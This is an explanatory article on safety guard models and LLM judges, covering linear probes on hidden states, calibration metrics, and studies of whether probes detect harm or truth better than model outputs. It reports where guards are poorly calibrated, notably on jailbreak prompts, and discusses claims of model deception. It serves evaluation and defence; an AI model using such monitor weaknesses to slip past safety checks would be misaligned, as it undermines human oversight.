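# Do internal probes on safety classifiers know more than their outputs say?

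## How do guard and judge models produce a verdict, and what is a probe?

Guard models and judge models are language models that assess text. A guard model labels a prompt, a reply or an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A judge model grades other models' answers or picks the better of two. Both output their decision, called the verdict, as a few tokens (words or word fragments). To produce those tokens, the model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It can sometimes distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, or correct answers from incorrect ones, when the verdict fails to distinguish them.

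A company can train its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. A guard is a separate model that checks the chatbot's inputs and outputs. It can therefore still catch harmful text after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*.

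Much of the research concerns three families of guards whose weights anyone can download. The first was Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and replies that Meta's in-house testers had labeled. The safety policy is part of the model's input, so an operator can change the list of forbidden categories without retraining.

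WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), is trained on about 87,000 items to classify whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request. Refusal needs its own label because harm labels don't distinguish a needless refusal from a correct answer when both are harmless, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process.

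Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and works in up to 119 languages, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The operator can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). All three families are still standard points of comparison. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard, includes Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among its baselines.

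Judge models replace human graders where people would be too slow or expensive. Developers use them to rank models, score outputs during training and generate preference data, which record which of two answers is better. A pairwise judge receives two answers and outputs A, B or a tie. A pointwise judge receives one answer and outputs a number, on a scale from 1 to 10 in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) and from 0 to 100 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026). Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studies pairwise judges that do this. Some name the better answer, some score each answer, with the higher score winning, and some choose from a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

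### From a message to a verdict

Inan and colleagues illustrate Llama Guard with a short conversation in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The guard's input contains the task (assess the user, or assess the assistant), the list of unsafe categories, the conversation and the required output format. The output for the user's question is "safe". For the assistant's reply, it is "unsafe", followed on a new line by "O3", the code for criminal planning.

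Software first cuts this whole input into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds it to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block then transforms that vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

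These vectors are large. The Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a 500-token input produces about 65 million numbers.

The hidden state at the last input token matters most. Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so this is the only hidden state that can draw on the entire input. The model also uses it to compute the next token. At the final layer, the model multiplies this hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model outputs the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

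In Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first output token gives the verdict. In other guards, the verdict comes slightly later. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, for example, writes a safety label, a category of harm and, for replies, whether the assistant refused. Users have to extract the label from this text, which *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, does by pattern matching. Qwen3Guard's streaming version uses extra output layers to classify a reply token by token as it appears, and writes no label token.

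The label token comes with a probability, and this carries more information than the label. Liu and colleagues compute it by taking the logits of the two label tokens, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to one:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $z$ stands for a logit. Suppose that for the tiger reply the logit of "unsafe" is 4.2 and that of "safe" is 1.2. Then $e^{4.2}$ is about 66.7 and $e^{1.2}$ about 3.3, so the probability of "unsafe" is 66.7 / 70.0, or about 0.95. Only the difference of 3.0 matters, so logits of 14.2 and 11.2 would also give 0.95. The formula leaves out all other words, so the result would still be 0.95 if the model had put most of its probability on some third, irrelevant word.

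### Four readings of one model

A researcher who wants to know how a model assesses the tiger reply has four places to look.

The verdict is the word "unsafe". A deployed system normally acts on this word, which is the same whether the model was close to the decision threshold or far from it.

The output score is the difference between the two logits, 3.0, or equivalently the probability, 0.95. It ranks items by how strongly the output leans toward "unsafe", and an operator can choose the threshold for blocking. The guard blocks the tiger reply at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it through at 0.97. The score is easy to obtain when the verdict is the first token of the output. It is harder to obtain from judges that reason first, and Radharapu and colleagues consider calibration methods that adjust a single token's logits inapplicable to them.

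The stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", that the model writes when asked. For example, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* required its pairwise judges to give a confidence rating with their choice. The stated confidence is generated token by token, like the verdict, and need not match the output score.

The fourth reading, the probe, computes a score from a hidden state inside the model instead of from the model's output. If a probe does better than the output on the same items, the difference in performance is the internal-output gap.

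### How a linear probe works

Probes of this kind go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: a probe takes a measurement and leaves the network as it was. For a question with two answers, a linear probe is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

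where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −1) and a constant of 0.2. The sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the probability is about 0.77. Training means finding the weights and the constant that best fit a set of labeled examples. This is a quick calculation with no bad local solutions to get stuck in, and the language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

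The guard's output score has nearly the same form as a probe's. Jiao and Anderson (2026) note in *Agent Safety From Within* that the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is a fixed linear readout of the final layer. This readout uses weights that the guard's training has set, namely the "unsafe" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "safe" row. A probe can read a different layer, and it learns its own weights from examples that the researcher supplies. Jiao and Anderson's probe for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B has only 2,560 weights and a constant, about a millionth of the number of parameters that full fine-tuning would adjust.

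Three choices go into a probe, and each can change the result.

The first step in training a probe is choosing a layer. In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, probes on later layers almost always did better. That pattern may not hold in language models, so researchers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is a set of examples reserved for this choice. If they picked the best of 32 layers by test score instead, the score they reported would be partly luck. Jiao and Anderson choose the layer using only the training data, refit the probe, and score it on the test set once. They also penalize large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can memorize the examples. Alain and Bengio also warn that measurements from a probe that has overfitted in this way are meaningless.

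Whoever builds a probe must also choose which tokens' hidden states to use. The last token is the natural choice because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. The alternative is to average the hidden states over all tokens. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful prompts and replies. Jiao and Anderson try both methods and choose between them using validation data.

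The training labels matter most, because they determine what the probe's number means. Jiao and Anderson train on whether an agent's actions were unsafe, so a score of 0.77 is the estimated chance that they were. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), Mukherjee and Sitaram train on which of two answers people preferred. Radharapu and colleagues train on whether the judge's verdict was correct, so 0.77 is the estimated chance that the judge was right, whichever answer it chose. Their probe can therefore substitute for the judge's stated confidence. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains on whether a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places. Results from probes trained on different labels are not interchangeable, even on the same model.

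### Measuring detection

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. It flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. That sounds low, yet 45 of the guard's 125 flags are wrong, more than a third, because harmless messages are so much more common. Two other figures capture this. Precision is the share of flags that are right (80 of 125, or 0.64), and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard catches (0.80). The F1 score combines them:

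$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 0.71 in this case. Many papers report macro-F1 instead. It averages the F1 score for finding harmful messages with the F1 score for finding harmless ones (0.96 here), and comes to about 0.84. The two versions can differ a good deal on the same results, so it pays to check which one a paper uses.

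F1 depends on where the line between safe and harmful is set. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes use the same model and the same outputs, but their scores differ. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark the order reverses, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The benchmarks use different standards for what counts as harmful, and each mode suits one of them. The averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the better mode for each benchmark, which makes the model look slightly better compared with rivals that have only one mode.

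AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Say two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Jiao and Anderson also use a stricter measure, rank accuracy, which compares each unsafe item only with a closely matched safe one. A high AUROC does not mean that a detector works well once deployed, because someone still has to pick a threshold. The threshold should come from data outside the test set, as it does in *PGuard*.

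All of these measures treat the benchmark's labels as the truth, but the labels are uncertain. Three people labeled each item in WildGuard's test set. Their agreement on whether a reply was harmful was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rao and colleagues used the majority label and dropped items without a majority.

### Measuring confidence

A detector can rank items correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Halving every score in the AUROC example would leave the AUROC at 0.75. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so a "safe" verdict with a 0.05 probability of "unsafe" has a confidence of 0.95.

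Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. Take ten verdicts at 0.95 confidence, of which seven are right. Accuracy is 0.70, and the gap is 0.25. Add ten more at 0.55, of which six are right, for a gap of 0.05. The ECE over all twenty is then 0.15.

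The result depends on bin width, which is a known weakness. Radharapu and colleagues use bins of 0.1 but trust the Kuiper statistic more because it needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the verdicts by confidence, keep a running total of the difference between outcome and confidence, and measure the distance between the total's highest and lowest points. Lower values are better for both measures.

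ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge that is right in seven cases out of ten and always reports 0.70 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the three errors. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does depend on this separation, and for this judge it is 0.21. A probe that gives 0.9 to the seven correct verdicts and 0.2 to the three wrong ones has a worse ECE, 0.13, but a much better Brier score, 0.019. Anyone who reviewed only its low-scoring cases by hand would catch every mistake.

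## What would it mean for a model to know more than it says?

A guard's output score is already a linear reading of a hidden state. Whether a model "knows more than it says" is therefore a question of how much better another reading of its hidden states can be.

### The output score as a built-in probe

Before applying the unembedding matrix, the model normalizes the final hidden state $h_L$, which puts its numbers on a standard scale, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If $w$ stands for a token's weights in the matrix, the logits of the two verdict tokens are

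$$z_{\text{unsafe}} = w_{\text{unsafe}} \cdot \text{norm}(h_L), \qquad z_{\text{safe}} = w_{\text{safe}} \cdot \text{norm}(h_L)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the output score:

$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = (w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}) \cdot \text{norm}(h_L)$$

Suppose the normalized state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights for "unsafe" are (1, 0, 2) and the weights for "safe" are (0, 1, 1). The logits are 3 and −0.5, so the score is 3.5. Subtracting the "safe" weights from the "unsafe" weights gives (1, −1, 1), and the dot product of this vector with the state is also 3.5. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the earlier formula for $p(\text{unsafe})$ by $e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}$ gives $\sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$, so $p(\text{unsafe})$ is the output of a linear probe on the normalized state with a constant of zero.

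In at least one guard, Llama Guard 3, this score almost always agrees with the verdict. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, across 3,742 items, the sign of the score matched the generated verdict 99.6% of the time. The two verdict tokens held at least 99.8% of the probability on every item.

A trained probe differs from this built-in one in layer, position, direction and access to labels. Its constant also differs, but that only moves the threshold.

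The choice of layer matters because a probe can detect information at layers where the output weights cannot yet decode it. Researchers check this with the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of how the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B does sums, probes identified the digit with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24, but the logit lens found nothing meaningful until layer 30. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens is biased toward certain words until the very end of the network, so a poor reading is weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

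In long answers, how well a probe works can depend on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last generated token reached an AUROC of 0.71, while one on the last token of the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85.

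One can isolate the direction by holding the hidden state fixed and changing only the weights that decode it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this by decoding a state with the unembedding matrix from another stage of the same model's training. Any change in the logits must then come from the unembedding matrix.

The easiest difference to overlook between a probe and a model's output is that the probe was trained on labels. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with those of probes on the final layer's last hidden state, so both readings came from the same layer and position. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but only the probe had been trained on labeled questions. When the researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labeled questions, its output beat the probe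 on two of three datasets, by 6.9% and 4.0%, and lost on the other by 1.7%. Much of a probe's lead over an output that wasn't trained on labels can therefore come from the labels.

### Threshold, calibration and ranking

A safety classifier's verdict can do worse than a probe because its threshold is in the wrong place, its probabilities are miscalibrated, or its score ranks items in the wrong order. Only a wrong ranking means that the output score lacks information the probe has.

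A guard model might give three harmful messages output scores of −1, −2 and −3, and three harmless ones −4, −5 and −6. A negative score means that "safe" is the more likely token, so the guard labels all six messages safe. Yet every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. An operator who blocks everything above −3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for "unsafe", catches all the harmful messages with no false alarms.

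The guard's probabilities are also badly calibrated. They average 0.08, although half of the messages are harmful. Rescaling, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant, can repair this. Here, just adding 3.5 to every score raises the average probability to 0.50 and cuts the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.06.

Now suppose that the harmful messages score −1, −4 and −5, and the harmless ones −2, −3 and −6. All six verdicts are still "safe". The harmful message at −1 outscores all three harmless ones, but those at −4 and −5 outscore only the one at −6. Five of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, for an AUROC of 5/9, or 0.56. Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change their order. No threshold classifies more than four of the six messages correctly. An operator could still calibrate this guard by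 moving all its probabilities closer to 0.5, but it would be of little use for separating harmful messages from harmless ones.

Comparing a probe with the classifier's verdicts alone would show the same large gap in both cases. In the first case, rescaling the classifier's scores with two parameters fitted to a handful of labeled examples would close the gap. Comparing AUROCs would show this, since rescaling doesn't change AUROC.

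Better calibration accounted for much of the probes' advantage over outputs in experiments by Liu, Casper and colleagues. In most disagreements between probe and output, at least one of them had low confidence. Earlier writers had spoken of deception, which would require the output to be confidently wrong while the probe was confidently right. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets and common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements. On CREAK, GPT-J's output was barely better than guessing (50.4%, against 71.0% for the probe), and the probes also made many errors. A weighted average of probe and output beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the outputs evidently carried some information that the linear probes had missed.

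### Why "the information is in there" is too weak a claim

A model computes its verdict from its hidden states, so any information in the verdict must already be in them. The hidden states also contain much more, which is unsurprising because the input text does too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) made this point about BERT, an earlier language model. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. If every sentence produces different hidden states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so processing loses no information either. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information as the sentence.

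In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for models of the kind used as guards and judges, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights, and ordinary training preserves the property. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm also reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to the model's full output, meaning the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore learn as much from that full output as from the hidden states.

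Any interesting claim has to be about readers with limited means. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the classical theory these contain all the information about the enemy's plans, but anyone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

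$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise about the label $Y$ that any permitted reader can reach after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without seeing $X$. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true label. If half of all messages are harmful, a reader who sees nothing has a surprise of 1 bit. Suppose the best linear reader of the hidden state gives every true label a probability of 0.9. Its surprise is 0.15 bits, so the state holds 0.85 bits of usable information. If the best rescaling of the output score gives every true label a probability of only 0.6, the score holds 0.26 bits.

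Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decoding a message does. A model's layers can likewise turn a text in which harm is hard to detect into a vector from which a linear probe can detect it.

Researchers disagree about which probes to allow. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the information. But they also argue that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the model, and they conclude that research should turn to how easily information can be extracted. A practical argument for using linear probes on guards and judges is that the output score is also a linear readout, so the comparison is between readouts of the same kind. Some of what a linear probe extracts may still be available from much simpler features of the text, so Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021),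 in *Conditional probing*, measure only what a representation adds to a baseline.

### Decodable, influential, used

In their study of judge models, Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three increasingly strong claims one might make about the information when a probe ranks items better than the output score does.

The information is decodable if a probe can predict the label from hidden states on new items. This doesn't show that later layers use it. For example, a probe might detect perfectly whether a message is in French, even in a guard whose verdicts don't depend on the language.

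Information in a hidden state is causally influential if changing it changes the output. Researchers test this by editing the hidden state while the model runs. They may push it along the probe's direction, remove that direction, or copy in the state from another input. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes how Li and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of false answers by shifting activations along directions that correlate with truth. However, such an edit can produce a hidden state that no ordinary input would, so the model's response may not reflect how it normally works.

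The claim that the model used the information means that this direction helped produce the verdict in an unedited run. To support it, a researcher would have to show that the verdict changes with natural variation along the direction, and that it stops doing so when the researcher blocks only that route. Decoding alone cannot establish this, and a direction that changes the verdict when edited may still play little part in ordinary verdicts.

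When a probe is right and the model's verdict is wrong, the information the probe decoded did not determine the verdict and may have played no part in it. A large internal-output gap is therefore, if anything, evidence against what the everyday phrase "it knows more than it says" suggests, which is that the model reached the right judgment and then withheld it. This distinction matters for the claim that a guard recognized a harmful message and then mislabeled it, but not for building a better detector, which only requires that the information be decodable.

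### Hidden knowledge in factual question answering

The idea that a model's internal states can differ from its outputs developed in research on factual questions, where right and wrong are easier to establish than safe and unsafe. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found directions for truth without labels by comparing the hidden states of contrasting sentences. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models*, their probes often did better than asking the model directly. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on statements built from tables of facts. These probes also beat the model's own predictions, but their scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

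To study wrong answers, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, including ones where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. The probe added little where the model was already mostly right. The researchers concluded that a model may encode the correct answer and still generate an incorrect one. But a probe trained on one task rarely outperformed the output logits on another unless the tasks needed similar skills, which is evidence against a single, general signal for truth.

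Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a formal definition. They start with a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not. A scoring method assigns each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is

$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

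An external method may use only the probabilities of output tokens to score answers, while an internal one may use hidden states. Both are evaluated with $K$, which resembles AUROC but compares answers only within the same question. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and ranking by the probability of "correct", put five in the right order. A probe ordered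 all eight correctly. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer, like the guard with the perfect ranking and six "safe" verdicts.

Across three models, each tested on about 1,700 questions, the probe's $K$ averaged 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct, but when the researchers added the correct answer, the probe ranked it above all the wrong ones.

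Because $K$ depends only on how answers are ranked, a bad threshold or poor calibration cannot explain these results. It is less clear whether the probe's access to labels explains them. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three, none of which was fitted to labels. The probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions.

### Do the signals track truth or recall?

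In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) challenge the interpretation of such results, arguing that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. Such recall often coincides with a correct answer, but not always. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training data. Both answers are wrong, but the one about Obama comes from the kind of recall that also produces correct answers.

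To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on 12,293 questions. The researchers then tested five detectors: three probes, the probability of the answer token, and the popularity of the subject on Wikipedia. On LLaMA, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the others. The best probe in every case read the last token:

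| Model and type of error | Last-token probe | Answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, associated | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, associated | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B, unassociated | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The gap between probe and output is wider for associated errors than for unassociated ones (0.20 and 0.07 on LLaMA). The probe detects some signal in associated errors that the output probability misses, but far too little to rely on. Fine-tuning also had limited success with these errors. After training on 1,000 of them, LLaMA refused to answer in only 33% of new cases of that kind, compared with 82% for unassociated errors.

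The researchers sorted errors by how strongly the subject affected the output, so some of the contrast inside the model between errors with strong and weak effects is to be expected. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and point out that corrupting hidden states directly gave the same pattern.

*Inside-Out* already answers part of the challenge through its design. Its probe compares answers to the same question, so the popularity of the subject cannot help it. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, to keep it from just learning whether the model had an answer. In the Volvo example, the BMW answers even look like errors of association, and the probe ranked them correctly. But the researchers did not sort the wrong answers by origin, so it is unclear how much of the 40% advantage would remain on errors of association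 alone.

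## How reliable are the probabilities that guard models give their verdicts?

Suppose an operator blocks every message that a guard rates at least 90% likely to be unsafe, and sends those between 50% and 90% to human reviewers. This works as planned only if the guard's probabilities are well calibrated. Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of guard calibration in October 2024. They tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and found poor calibration even in guards that classify well.

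Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge, a guard that checks only replies, to 28.0% for a classifier built for the attack benchmark HarmBench. On WildGuard's own test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts more than 90% confidence. All nine guards except MD-Judge and the two versions of Nvidia's Aegis guard tended to be overconfident.

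A guard's calibration can also vary widely with the source of the text. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. When guards assessed replies to jailbreaks, their calibration also varied with the chatbot that had written the reply. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar.

Calibration was worst on the jailbreak prompts themselves. ECE on these ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard, although WildGuard still classified them well, with an F1 of 92.8%. All six guards that handle both prompts and replies were better calibrated on the replies. ECE was similar for short and long jailbreaks, so length did not explain the high values.

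Overconfidence cannot account for all of these figures. Confidence never exceeds 100%, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most that bin's error rate, and all such bins together can add no more to the ECE than the guard's overall error rate. Llama Guard missed 13 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, but its ECE there was 32.6%, so at least 19.6 points must come from bins in which it was right more often than its confidence implied. If all of the jailbreak prompts count as harmful, WildGuard's F1 score of 92.8% means that it missed about 13% of them, which also leaves more than 20 points of its ECE to underconfidence.

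Liu and colleagues traced some of the bad probabilities to the guards' sensitivity to single words and, when classifying replies, to the prompt. Llama Guard gave a 75.5% probability of "safe" to a prompt consisting of a single space, but 18.2% to the word "unsafe" alone. When the researchers replaced replies with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones, though a blank reply is harmless in both cases.

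### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Two methods adjust a guard's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling multiplies every output score by the same number, and contextual calibration adds the same constant to every score.

Temperature scaling divides both label logits by a number $T$, the temperature. For the tiger reply, which has an output score of 3.0, a temperature of 2 gives a score of 1.5 and lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.95 to 0.82. Temperatures above 1 move all probabilities toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away. To find $T$, one runs the guard on labeled examples and picks the value that gives the lowest average log loss. Dividing by $T$ never changes a score's sign, so the verdicts stay the same.

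Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. It starts by running the guard on an input without content, for which Liu and colleagues used a single space. Any preference for one label on this input counts as bias. The method then divides each label's probability on a real message by that label's probability on the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to one. If $s$ is the output score of the message and $s_0$ that of the blank input, this amounts to

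$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s - s_0$$

Llama Guard 3 gives the blank prompt a 90.5% probability of "safe", so $s_0 = \ln(0.095/0.905) = -2.25$, and the correction adds 2.25 to every score. This raises a score of −1 (a 27% probability of "unsafe") to 1.25 (78%), which changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", something temperature scaling cannot do.

The table gives average ECE in percent before and after each correction. A dash marks guards that don't classify prompts.

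| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Replies: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis (defensive) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis (permissive) | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
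| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for replies. Contextual calibration gave the lowest ECE on prompts for four of six guards, but it never lowered the average by more than 2.9 points, and it made WildGuard's calibration much worse.

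WildGuard's results on individual benchmarks suggest why. WildGuard gives the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe", so after the correction it labels a prompt unsafe whenever the original probability of "unsafe" was above 0.5%. On the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, the correction cut its ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's benchmark, where 69% of the prompts are safe, ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. A blank prompt really is safe, but the method assumes that an unbiased guard would give it a 50% probability of "safe". The correction therefore removes a correct judgment along with any bias.

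A third method, batch calibration, estimates the constant from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabeled messages. It has a similar weakness when most of the batch is harmful. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

Temperature scaling brought only modest gains because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other benchmarks. The method worked better when they used 100 examples from the same source as the test data. Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts then fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% for the XSTest temperature. On replies, Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it to 13.0%.

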